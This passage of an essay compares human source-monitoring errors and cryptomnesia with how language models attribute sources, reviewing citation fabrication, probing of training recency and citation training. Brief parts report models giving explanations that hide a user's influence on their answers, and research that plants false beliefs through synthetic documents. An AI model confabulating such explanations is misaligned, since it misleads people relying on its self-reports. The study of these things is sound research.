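Perfect and Stark explain both results with the source monitoring framework. Improving an idea takes creative effort, which leaves memory traces like those left by thinking of it. A week later, people confuse the two and misjudge whose idea it was. But they can also tell from the same traces that they have met the idea before, which is enough for them to reject it in the generate-new task.

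Similar mistakes occur outside this procedure. Participants in the chatbot experiment often claimed ideas as their own that they had only written up. People also sometimes claim to have performed actions they only watched. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes one explanation, which is that watching an action makes the brain rehearse it, leaving a memory similar to that of doing it.

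Better memory doesn't explain why people claim ideas they have improved as their own. In the first experiment, imagining an idea raised correct recall at least as much as improving it did, but didn't increase plagiarism. Personal relevance doesn't explain the effect either, because people didn't claim ideas more often when the improvements suited their own lives.

Earlier experiments, which Perfect and Stark review, ruled out other explanations. *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) found that improving ideas once could triple plagiarism, even when people could earn money by avoiding it. In a later study, improving ideas twice raised it by up to 13 times. When people only imagined improvements that somebody else had made, they were no more likely to claim the idea, so having a richer version of an idea in mind is not enough to make people claim it.

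Two of these earlier studies separate the tasks even more clearly. In one, the experimenters told people that judges had rated their group's ideas, but the ratings were arbitrary. The number of improvements people made affected plagiarism in the recall-own task but not in the generate-new task, while the supposed quality of the ideas affected plagiarism in the generate-new task but not in the recall-own task. In the other study, an actor posed as either an expert or a novice. The actor's supposed expertise affected plagiarism only in the generate-new task, and improvement affected it only in the recall-own task. A difference in difficulty between the tasks would not easily explain these double dissociations.

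People who claim an improved idea may not be entirely wrong. If Anna added live music and a surprise guest to Tom's plan, the dinner she announces in June is partly her idea. Claiming an improved idea still counts as an error, because the instructions asked people for the ideas they had given in the first session. But some people may have remembered the improved version, reasonably felt that they had a share in it, and written it down. The comparison with improving an idea for an older adult doesn't rule this out, because that also gives people a share in the idea.

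### Do people favour themselves?

Cryptomnesia can look like vanity. Macrae and colleagues called it "kleptomnesia". People tend to overestimate what they contribute to joint work. In a 1979 study, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked people such as husbands and wives how much of various shared tasks they each did, and the two partners' estimates often added up to more than 100%.

The standard procedure can't test whether people favour themselves, because participants recall only their own ideas, so the only source error they can make is to claim someone else's. Hollins and colleagues therefore added a recall-partner task. In their first experiment, 40 students worked in pairs, taking turns to think of words beginning with pairs of letters such as BE. After three minutes of Sudoku, they recalled their own words for half the letter pairs and their partner's words for the other half.

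When students tried to recall their own words, 6.5% of their answers were their partner's, and when they tried to recall their partner's words, 17.4% were their own. In a second experiment with categories such as fruit and furniture, these figures were 5.7% and 16.3% after a day, and 13.4% and 30.6% after a week. As a share of what they wrote down, people credited their own words to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's words as their own.

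However, this doesn't mean that people favour their partners, because they also remember their own words better. When they search for their partner's words, many of their own come to mind and relatively few of their partner's do. Hollins and colleagues allowed for this by looking separately at the words that came from each person. Of the words students recalled in either task, they wrongly credited 11.3% of their own to their partner and wrongly claimed 16.9% of their partner's as their own. This difference was not statistically reliable, and in two of the later experiments the average difference was in the opposite direction. A small bias towards oneself could have gone undetected in samples of this size, but there is no sign of a large one.

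In their last experiment, they studied 81 people to find out how the errors arise. While trying to recall one person's ideas, people wrote down everything that came to mind, putting the answers they believed were right in one column and everything else in another. Each person had originally given 64 answers.

| | Wrong person's ideas that came to mind | Of these, reported as right |
|---|---|---|
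| **Recalling own ideas, after a day** | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| **Recalling own ideas, after a week** | 28.6 | 8.3 |
| **Recalling partner's ideas, after a day** | 42.7 | 5.7 |
| **Recalling partner's ideas, after a week** | 39.7 | 12.2 |

After a day, people trying to recall their own ideas also thought of dozens of their partner's, but correctly rejected more than nine out of ten. After a week, they thought of fewer of their partner's ideas but mistook three times as many of them for their own. Plagiarism therefore increased because people became worse at rejecting their partner's ideas.

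People also tended to attribute unfamiliar answers to their partner. After a day, words that neither person had said made up about 11% of what people listed as their partner's ideas but only 3% of what they listed as their own. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. It isn't universal. In the chatbot experiment, people who had forgotten where an idea came from leaned slightly towards claiming it. Marsh and colleagues found that the balance between claiming ideas and crediting them to others varied with group size, which suggests that people partly guess based on how many of the ideas were theirs.

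The famous cases are nearly all about people claiming other people's ideas as their own, partly because someone who credits their own idea to another person gives nobody a reason to sue. That reverse error does happen. In 1984 Steven Tyler, the singer of Aerosmith, reportedly heard one of the band's own songs on the radio and suggested recording a cover of it.

These experiments show that people can plagiarise without favouring themselves, but the participants had little to gain from being credited with a word like "bean". A songwriter with a hit or a scientist hoping for a prize may well check an idea's source less carefully when the answer suits them.

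### Could it all be guessing?

Lange and Hollins used a computer simulation to see how much of people's performance they could reproduce without any memory. They first ran an experiment in which pairs of people took turns making shapes such as A, X and 4 with their bodies, four ways each for 15 shapes. The next day, some participants repeated their own actions, and others repeated the ones they had watched their partner perform. The analysis covered 37 people.

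The researchers then counted how often anyone in the experiment had used each action for each shape. The simulated participants drew actions at random in proportion to these counts, so they gave common actions more often, as someone guessing would. Each gave as many answers as the matching real participant had, and the researchers ran the simulation 500 times.

Guessing produced about as many source errors, in which people claimed their partner's actions, as real participants made. But it failed to match their number of correct answers and produced too many actions that neither person had performed, so the participants were clearly using memory. As in the sports example, two effects of memory may have cancelled out, with the first session bringing some of the partner's actions to mind and also helping people to reject them. Still, the result makes a count of plagiarised answers weak evidence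 of cryptomnesia on its own.

Lange and Hollins next made each simulated participant's own actions more likely to come to mind, as though the participant remembered them better. This was enough to reproduce the results for people recalling their own actions. People could produce those results just by reporting whatever came to mind most easily, without considering where it came from.

The same simulation did badly at modelling how people recall their partner's actions, because it kept producing the person's own. Setting it to discard the first actions that came up, because the easiest to recall were probably the person's own, mostly replaced them with actions that nobody had performed. Making the partner's actions more memorable didn't help, because the simulation then discarded those too. Real people gave more right answers than wrong ones. Lange and Hollins conclude that people probably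 use details of the memory, such as what they saw, as well as its strength.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the failure may be partly due to the rule they chose. Discarding the first half of everything that comes to mind is a crude way to pick out memories of moderate strength, and a subtler rule might have worked better.

The two-column experiment by Hollins and colleagues is better evidence against an account based only on strength. If people claimed whatever felt strongest, they should have claimed their partner's ideas, which they had heard, more readily than words that nobody had said. But after a day, people recalling their own ideas claimed only about 8% of their partner's ideas that came to mind, compared with 17% of the new words. They must have remembered details that identified the ideas as their partner's. After a week the two rates were nearly equal, at 29% and 27%, as one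 would expect if those details had faded.

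## The argument from human memory to language models

Researchers have borrowed terms such as source amnesia and cryptomnesia to describe the mistakes of language models. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) proposed six psychological terms to replace "hallucination", the common word for false statements from a model. Their example of source amnesia comes from LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta. They asked it for a description of detritivores, animals that feed on dead organic matter, and then for a citation. It gave a brief description, then produced a citation and summary of a paper that doesn't exist.

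This shows that a model can describe something and then fail to name a real source. It is weak evidence of amnesia, because nobody knows whether the model ever had a record to lose. Many textbooks and web pages describe what detritivores eat, so there was probably no single source to remember. Also, someone who asks for a citation usually wants a supporting source they can check, and most people would look one up rather than try to recall where they learned the fact. Berberette and colleagues list confabulation, in which people produce false memories without meaning to deceive, as a separate kind of error. The invented paper fits that description at least as well.

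Newer models also invent references. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 of them and found that between 14% and 95% of their citations were invalid, depending on the model.

In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to cryptomnesia. They imagine a scholar who uses a paragraph from ChatGPT without knowing that it closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. They compare this "AI-mediated cryptomnesia" to taking advice from a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and has forgotten the source. The colleague alone could meet all three conditions for cryptomnesia. With ChatGPT, the conditions are split between two parties, since the model was trained on Smith's paper but the scholar sincerely believes the idea is new. They also point out that the model might have produced the idea by chance even if Smith had never written the paper.

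In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested the comparison by giving models a version of the word-pair task that psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people.

### The argument in four steps

Put in full, the argument behind these comparisons is:

1. A model, like a person, can keep a fact without a usable record of its source.
2. When someone asks for the source, the model infers one from the cues available at that moment.
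3. The model's cues and biases resemble a person's.
4. So conditions that raise source errors in people should raise them in models.

### Was there ever a record to lose?

Most training text isn't clearly labeled with its source, so a model may never receive that information, like a person who never noticed who was speaking. The model still has no usable record of the source, but the conclusion becomes less likely. Some of the conditions that affect people's source memory work by bringing back stored details, and better cues can't do that for a model that stored none.

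Developers sometimes add labels to training documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a document's web address before its text, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) compares labels placed before the text with labels placed after it. When the label comes first, the model learns to predict the text from the label but not the label from the text, because training doesn't count errors in predicting the label. Those errors count when the label comes last, so only that arrangement trains the model to predict a document's source from its content.

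Both projects aimed to make training more efficient, not to help models name sources. In the first, topic labels written by another model worked about as well as web addresses. So a model that benefits from web addresses may be using them to identify the topic rather than the source.

In the essay *knowledge and memory*, Sloan makes a more basic objection, that models have no memory at all because they have no experiences. On this view, a model's weights are more like inherited DNA. But the argument requires only that a document changed the model's later answers, and the counterfactual test can establish that whether or not training resembles living through an event. Sloan's point does make it less likely that models and people make errors in the same way. People mostly name a source by recalling the occasion when they encountered it. A model with no such occasions to recall may be more like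 someone trying to say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France.

That person would also struggle to name a source because they have heard the fact hundreds of times. Likewise, many documents may jointly cause a model's answer, rather than any single one. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew larger and were trained on more text, but many still did not.

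The best reply is to restrict the argument to facts that have only one source. Schacter and colleagues did this with people by inventing facts, and researchers can do the same with a model by planting invented facts in its training text. The restricted argument, however, has little bearing on common knowledge, such as what detritivores eat.

### Inferring a source or reciting one

A model could also name the right source without inferring anything. Scientific papers often contain sentences like "Smith (1975) found that", and a model may learn the name along with the finding. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, found signs of this in 100 references that GPT-4.1 produced on twenty computing topics. Among the 81 that were at least partly correct, the model reproduced the details more accurately for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm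 of the citation count). Above roughly 1,000 citations, it reproduced them almost word for word.

A recalled citation can be useful and still name the wrong causal source. A model that learned a finding from a textbook crediting Smith may cite Smith rather than the textbook. People do this too, and often they should, since a student asked who discovered something should name the discoverer, not the lecturer. But naming Smith only requires knowing that Smith made the discovery, which is item memory, so we can't infer anything about source monitoring from it.

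Researchers could avoid this problem by putting the facts and the source names in separate training articles. Suppose they invent two newspapers, the *Harbour Gazette* and the *Valley Post*, each with a distinctive style. Some articles include the newspaper's name but none of the test facts, and others include the facts but not the name. If the model correctly identifies which newspaper reported a fact, it can't be reproducing a sentence that links the two, because the training text doesn't contain one. It would have to connect the fact with a style and the style with a name, which is much closer to inferring a source from cues.

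In a conversation, the model may simply look up who wrote what, because the earlier messages are still in its context window. Ranjan and colleagues interpret some of their results this way, saying that a model needed retrieval, not source monitoring, to identify itself as the source of a word it had produced moments earlier in the same turn. A fairer test would put a lot of other material between the words and the question.

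### Do models have similar cues and biases?

A model has no counterpart to Anna's memory of Tom's voice. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists emotion and personal experience among the main differences between human and model memory.

However, the source monitoring framework doesn't depend on any particular kind of cue. For a model, vocabulary, layout and surrounding topics might serve the same purpose as Tom's voice. A conversation also has markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. But the theory is already flexible, and it becomes more so if researchers can also choose what counts as a model's equivalent cue. To apply a human finding to models, they need to name that cue before they see the results.

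The evidence on whether language models share human memory biases is mixed. In the DRM (Deese-Roediger-McDermott) task, people study related words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later often say they saw "sleep", which wasn't on the list. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) compares models with people, who accepted such unlisted words 70% of the time. It concludes that larger models don't make the same mistake, probably because they encode the list more reliably.

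In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models versions of 13 human tasks and did find the effect, but it was much weaker than in people. People falsely recognised related words 46 percentage points more often than unrelated ones, compared with 16 points for models. The battery also included a source memory task, in which participants said who had provided information in a story. When the story quoted the speaker directly, accuracy was lower by about 8 points for people and 3 for models. The models could still see the stories during this task, so it partly tested reading rather than memory.

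A close match with people's errors may have little to do with judging sources. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reproduced the DRM effect using only the numerical representations that a text-search model assigns to words. A word counted as "remembered" if its representation was close enough to those of the studied words, a rule that involves no judgement about where the word came from. With a cutoff that excluded all unrelated words, the rule accepted 58% of the missing words, compared with about 55% for people.

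Even if models used similar cues, some human findings would not carry over. Repeated recall makes people more likely to think they saw pictures they only imagined. But answering a question doesn't normally change a model's weights, so repeating the question in separate conversations should have no such effect. Repeating it within one conversation might, because the model's earlier answers stay in its context window.

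### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the comparison is that models and people infer sources from cues by the same mechanism, comparing what they recall with what they expect from each source. The weak version is only that research on human memory suggests hypotheses worth testing on models, which could be true even if the mechanisms have nothing in common.

Berberette and colleagues come closer to making the weak claim. They describe some of their terms as metaphors and recommend tools that imitate source monitoring. They do not assume that models can monitor their own thinking as people do.

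Similar behaviour supports the weak claim much more than the strong one. In another task from Hou and colleagues, people and models judged whether each letter matched the one two places earlier. Both gave more false positives for lures, which were letters designed to be mistaken for a match. But models also gave false positives for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people, so the similar effect of lures did not establish that people and models share a mechanism.

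The weak claim is easier to defend, but it can be so weak that it hardly matters, because almost any field could suggest an experiment to run on a model. Human memory research deserves particular attention only if its predictions hold where they differ from those of simpler explanations.

### Learned text statistics

One simpler explanation is that models learn patterns in text but not where each fact appeared. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that models resemble people in how they recall lists because of the statistics of the training text, not because of the model's design. When the model GPT-J read a list of 20 facts, how well it recalled each one depended on its place in the list, roughly as it does for people.

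On this account, a model names the source that usually accompanies claims of that sort. This fits the finding that GPT-4.1 reproduces famous references best. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do.

The tendency to continue text plausibly also explains how models invent references. In Niimi's example, GPT-4.1 combined surnames from one real paper with a real journal and a title resembling that of another work. Such a system would likely mix real parts in this way whether or not it had anything like source memory, though one could compare the error to Anna mistaking her memory of a menu for a memory of a newspaper.

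Later training also affects how often models invent sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest rates of invented references but gave far fewer citations than other models. It suggests their developers may have trained them to cite only when confidence is high. A low rate of invention may therefore reflect caution rather than a better record of sources, just as people's scores on source-memory tests depend partly on how they guess.

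### Confabulated explanations

The other rival explanation is that models make up plausible reasons for their answers, as people sometimes do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise word pairs, including "ocean-moon". Pairs like this raised the chance that students would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

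Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour using general theories about what usually causes what. If so, outsiders with the same theories should explain it equally well. To test this, women read about a job applicant and then said how details such as her spilling coffee had influenced their judgements. Other people, who saw only brief summaries of the details, predicted their effects. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were accurate about judgements of the applicant's intelligence, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the true effects. For judgements of how likeable she was, the readers' own reports correlated at −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

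*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes this test. It argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to want, and that comparing participants with outsiders is confounded. When both groups are right, for example, the participants may know from introspection what the outsiders correctly guess. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that the participants are guessing too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests a middle position, in which people can report some of the information involved in their thinking without having access to the process itself.

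Models can fail in a similar way. In *Did the Model Use That?*, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged a user's suggestion in no more than 31% of cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71%, but also credited suggestions in 65% of cases where they had made no difference. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) calls model explanations a "structural analog" of confabulation, because they can be plausible without reflecting what produced the answer.

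Confabulation overlaps with source monitoring, since people also guess a plausible source when they don't remember the real one. The disagreement is about whether models do anything more than guess. The two rival accounts can also both be true, because a model could learn from text what a plausible explanation sounds like.

### Predictions that could separate them

The outsider test suggests an experiment for models. Researchers could train a twin that is identical to the model except that it never saw the documents in question. They would then tell both models a fact and ask where it came from. To test source memory for a conversation, they would show the twin the ideas but not the messages in which they appeared. An ordinary second model would be a poorer comparison. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that much of a model's apparent advantage in reporting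 on itself comes from its similarity to itself rather than special access to its own workings.

The twin would also solve a problem that researchers have with people, which is that they can't observe guessing directly. If the twin names the right source at rate g and the original model does so at rate P, the share of facts for which the original has real source information, d, follows from the earlier model of memory and guessing:

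P = d + (1 − d)·g, so d = (P − g) / (1 − g)

For example, if the twin names the source correctly for 55% of facts from the *Gazette* and the original does so for 64%, then d = 0.09/0.45 = 0.2. This assumes that the original guesses as the twin does when it has no source information. If d is zero, plausible guessing is enough to explain the original's correct answers. If d is above zero, the original has learned something about its sources, but not necessarily in the way people do. To support the comparison with people, its errors would also have to depend on the cues that affect people's source judgments.

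The table lists six predictions of this kind. The ones about newspapers assume the design described earlier, in which invented facts are assigned to newspapers at random.

| Human finding | Expected model finding | Result that would favour the comparison over its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| People confuse similar sources more often than dissimilar ones. | The model confuses newspapers with similar styles more often. | Confusions depend on style even when the newspapers' names are equally common and plausible. The twin shows no such pattern. |
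| People who have forgotten a source tend to guess the expected one. | The model credits a recipe to a food magazine although it came from a sports paper. | All three accounts predict this error. Only the comparison predicts that the model will also identify unexpected sources more often than the twin does. |
| People make fewer misinformation errors when asked which source a detail came from. | After reading a report and a misleading summary, the model credits fewer of the summary's details to the report if asked which text contained them. | The benefit shrinks when both texts have the same style and layout. A twin that sees only the questions benefits less. |
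| People who improve someone else's idea are more likely to claim it, but not to offer it as new. | The model later lists more of the user's ideas as its own if it improved them, but does not offer more of them as new. | The model claims fewer ideas when the user writes the same improvements word for word. |
| Practice in recalling an item makes people surer of its source but no more accurate. | Extra training on a fact, without its source, makes the model surer of the source but no more accurate. | Confidence rises only for the practised facts, although the named sources are no more common or plausible than before. The twin's confidence does not rise. |
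| After a week, people are worse at rejecting a partner's ideas when recalling their own. | As a conversation gets longer, the model claims more of the user's earlier ideas as its own. | Errors increase with the amount of text in between, even for ideas that the model can still repeat. The twin's guesses about the same ideas stay the same. |

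## Whether training leaves a record of where a fact came from

The first premise of the argument is that a model can keep a fact without a usable record of its source. That could be true in different ways:

- The model has no record. Nothing in it distinguishes a fact from one source from a fact from another.
- The model has a record but can't report it. The record may affect what the model does, or researchers may find it from the outside, but asking for the source doesn't bring it out.
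- The model can report the record, but only after further training that teaches it how to answer the question.

People can also have records that they fail to report, such as the details of voices in Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's experiment.

When a model names the wrong source for a fact, it may have no record of the source, or it may have one that it can't report. Researchers can look for a record with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question). They can also train the model to name the sources of some facts and then test it on others, because the training might simply have taught it the right answers for the first set.

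### Telling early facts from late ones

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for a simple kind of record, that of when a model learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a nonsense string such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't draw on what it had already learned about them. A typical training item was a question about when sjdhf was born, with the answer "1st century BC". They split the people into six similar groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on one group after another, with five passes through each.

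Afterwards they asked the model a new type of question, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded its activations. They averaged these for each group and plotted the six averages, which fell roughly on a straight line in the order of training. The activations for individual names overlapped much more, but a probe could still tell names in the first group from names in the last more than 90% of the time when tested on names it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups next to each other in training were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

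Probes did no better than chance on a model that had learned all six groups mixed together from the start, so the names alone didn't reveal the answer. The result also held for models from another family, Qwen2.5, and for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and more varied wording, the probes were about 80% accurate.

To test whether a model could use this information itself, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained one on two groups of names in turn, then trained it further to say which stage a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the names left out of this further training. If it guessed evenly whenever it had no information, the formula from the previous section gives d ≈ 0.6, meaning that it had information about roughly 60% of the names. The model could therefore report this record after further training, but it is still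 unknown whether any model can use such a record without that training.

### Recency, familiarity or source?

A person can know when they learned something without knowing the source. Anna may be sure she heard about the restaurant recently but have no idea who told her. Further experiments in *Fresh in Memory* help show what the signal tracks.

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| **One earlier group again, as a seventh stage** | The group moves to the "most recent" end of the line. |
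| **15 passes through one group instead of five** | The group moves further towards the recent end. |
| **30 more passes through all six groups, mixed together** | Accuracy in telling the first group from the last falls from over 90% to about 63%. |
| **Every person in both of two stages, but with different questions in each** | Probes can tell which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and not at all after mixed training. |

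Repeating a group moved it to the recent end, so the signal can't simply be a record of when the model first learned the group. It also depends on how much the model trained on the group. Names the model had never seen were at the opposite end, so a single scale runs roughly from "never seen" through "seen long ago" to "seen recently".

This looks a lot like familiarity in people. The model's signal mixes recency with amount of exposure. Huppert and Piercy's patients seem to have mixed them too, judging how recently they had seen a picture by how familiar it felt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that with enough extra training, an early group would seem more recent than a later one, but 15 passes did not change the order.

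Recency can't be the whole explanation, however, because the six averages were still in their original order after the mixed training, when the model had seen every group equally recently. The signal also levelled off after the first few passes, whereas it should have kept fading if it reflected the average time of all exposures. One suggestion is that training leaves the difference in place because it does no harm.

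The experiment in which every person appeared in both stages comes closest to testing source memory. It made the people about equally familiar, so only the particular question could identify the stage. The weak result suggests that training leaves a record mostly of how the model encountered a person, and barely any record of how it encountered a particular fact about them. This is a bit like Anna knowing that she first heard of the restaurant long ago, but not whether she learned the closing day then or last week.

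The researchers also checked whether the probes were detecting something simpler, such as the model's confidence. They measured six properties of the activations, including their overall size, and seven properties of the model's predictions, including how uncertain they were. For each set of properties, they discarded names until the early and late groups had about the same mix, then trained new probes. At most positions in the question, the new probes did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size. Matching the groups on measures of the text the model generated afterward had a slightly larger effect, but it lowered accuracy by only several percentage points.

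These controls rule out the simplest versions of a familiarity account. But they cover only the properties that the researchers thought to measure, and confidence may take a form that none of them captures. Krasheninnikov and colleagues themselves suggest that the ordering, and a model's ability to tell known names from unknown ones, may both reflect "some notion of confidence". They also found that the lines from separately trained models ran almost parallel, which they take as a sign that the original model already had this direction in its activations. A general familiarity signal would explain that more easily than a record of stages the model had not yet gone through would.

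These results all come from fairly small models, narrow data, and training added after pretraining. In ordinary pretraining, developers usually shuffle the documents, so even a perfect memory of their order would rarely identify which document a fact came from.

Models without any training in reporting seem to rely on something even cruder. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on thousands of documents supporting a false claim, such as "cakes bake at 450°F", and then asked them what false information they had recently learned. The models sometimes named the right topic, but they did so about as often when asked for recently learned *true* information, so they were probably just mentioning whatever topic was most accessible. They named the trained topic less often when the training also included ordinary web text.

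### Sources that affect learning without leaving a label

A source can also affect what a model learns, even if the model can't name it afterwards. The clearest demonstration is Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave a model definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. The first string, "qwerty", is a tag that plays the part of a source. The experiment had two stages:

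1. The model learned definitions with two different tags, along with questions and answers about the people. One tag was always reliable: if it introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. The other was always unreliable: it might introduce abc as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.
2. The model learned new definitions with both tags, this time without any questions. All of these definitions were correct.

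The model then answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings, the model must have learned in the first stage which tag was reliable. The effect was small but consistent, and it disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right.

The researchers then used probes to look for a record of which tag had introduced xyz while the model answered a question about xyz. When the definitions had the order tag, alias, name, the probes could not identify the tag, or even detect whether the model had seen a definition of xyz at all. When the alias came before the tag, the probes could identify the tag. This makes sense, because only that order requires the model to predict the tag from "xyz" during training. The reliable tag had an advantage in both orders.

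So the source can influence how a model learns a fact without leaving a label that a probe can find. The tag may change the training step itself. After the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights more nearly in the direction that would also improve answers to related questions. Answering those questions would then not require looking up the tag. Something similar may happen in sleeper-effect studies when people who distrust a source from the start never take in its arguments.

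A failed probe is only modest evidence that a record is absent, since the model might store the tag in a form that a simple classifier can't read. How far the model had learned to give more weight to the reliable tag is also unclear. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with a new tag than with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. When the model instead learned everything in one stage, it did better with the reliable tag.

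The effect may also be hard to find outside such artificial data. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no real difference to how firmly the model believed the claims. Even a warning at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief weakened belief in only the most blatantly false claims. When asked directly, models easily recognised these documents as untrustworthy, but they apparently made little use of this during training.

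The two results don't necessarily conflict. In the earlier study, the tags perfectly predicted which definitions were right, and the model saw thousands of examples of this. In the later study, only the model's general expectations about credible sources counted against up to 40,000 documents that all agreed with one another.

Real web addresses can influence learning too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a model with 1.6 billion weights was trained with each document's web address placed before its text for the first 90% of training, then on plain text alone. It did as well on standard tests as a model trained in the usual way on 50% more data. Random strings worked equally well as long as documents from the same site shared a string, so the meaning of the addresses didn't matter. The gain may depend on prompt length, since Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025),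 in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a benefit only with longer prompts.

The model had also learned to link a site's address to the kind of text found there. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site before a set of commonsense questions, the model's score rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. The address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it from 54.7% to 53.6%. However, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cite Pretrain* that such hints do not give a model the ability to cite.

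Developers also have little reason to put the address after the text, where the model would have to learn to predict it. In *Beyond URLs*, putting addresses before the text raised the average score on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.7, while putting them after it raised the score only to 46.8. Putting the address first therefore helps performance more, but is less likely to produce a record that the model can report.

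### Adding the missing label

Khalifa and colleagues were the first to train a model specifically to name the documents behind its knowledge. They wrote 100,000 synthetic documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Each fact appeared in exactly one document, so it had only one correct source. Each document's label was made from the first letters of the people's surnames, for example "bro-goo-aus-joh".

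A small model, TinyLlama, was first trained on all the documents together with their labels. It was then trained to answer questions and give the right label, but only for half of the documents. The test used the other half.

Where the label appeared in the text greatly affected how often the model could name the source. When the label appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model answered most of the test questions correctly but hardly ever named the document. When it appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and gave the right label for 47.3% of those.

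End placement probably failed because the model had learned to produce the label after reading a whole document, while the test gave it just one fact. The researchers got around this by training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the label. It could then name many of the test documents, even though each label had appeared only at the end. This is like Anna trying to remember the rest of the conversation before she says who told her about the restaurant. Reciting helps the model because it recreates the text that came before the label in training.

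The right kind of repetition was also necessary. In the main experiments, the model saw several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents, instead of reordering the sentences, improved the model's answers but not its citations. This resembles the dissociation that Sanders and colleagues found when people practised words without their pictures, though copying a fact into other documents also gives it more than one source, which makes it harder to say which label is right.

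Khalifa and colleagues compared questions about different people with the same surname and found that the labels to which the model gave the highest probability hardly overlapped, which suggests that it was not guessing labels from surnames. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the labels were random eight-digit numbers, where the model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. With this many documents, guessing would almost never succeed, so g is close to zero and d is about 0.4.

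The model therefore had a record of its sources, and could report it for documents it had never practised on. However, this may not involve anything like source monitoring, because if a label follows every sentence, the model can learn it as part of the fact, just as it can learn the words "Smith (1975) found that". Labels after every sentence also increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Documents with more facts were harder to name.

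Huang and colleagues later extended this work from synthetic biographies to real documents. They restated the facts in many ways and trained the model both to recall facts from a title and to give the title for a fact. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to name the dataset that a response draws on, rather than the individual document. The models learned from five datasets, including medical conversations and questions about fictitious authors, and added a dataset tag whenever the prompt began with a special signal. The models gave the right tag about 96% of the time.

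That score is much higher than 47.3%, but choosing among five datasets is far easier than choosing among 100,000 documents. The test questions were also new to the models, so the models had to infer the dataset from what the questions and answers were like rather than recall it. A separate classifier with a billion weights, trained to sort responses by dataset, was right about 98% of the time. By Nisbett and Wilson's test, the models showed no special access to their own training, because an outsider did at least as well.

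Mo and colleagues tried to rule out guessing from style by turning two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with a single letter. The model still usually gave the right tag, while outside methods did far worse. But a single letter gives an outside method almost no evidence, whereas the model also had the question, whose topic may be enough to identify the dataset. Text can contain a lot of evidence about its origin. In *Beyond URLs*, classifiers applied to a model's later layers could tell which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article from at most its first 100 tokens. A model that names its sources correctly may therefore be inferring them from content and style, as the second premise of the argument proposes, without having kept any record of them.

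## Correct answers with wrong training documents

Huang and colleagues asked one of their models when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023. The model gave the right date, 19 May, but cited Wikipedia's article "Copenhagen", which doesn't mention it. The date comes from "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen", an invented article in the model's training text.

The argument's second and third premises predict errors like this. If a model infers its sources, and its biases resemble a person's, it should name a plausible source when it can't identify the real one. Schaper and Bayen's students did the same when they guessed that a toothbrush had been in the bathroom. But we can't tell from one example how often models make this mistake, or whether they do anything other than guess.

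### Teaching a model to cite from memory

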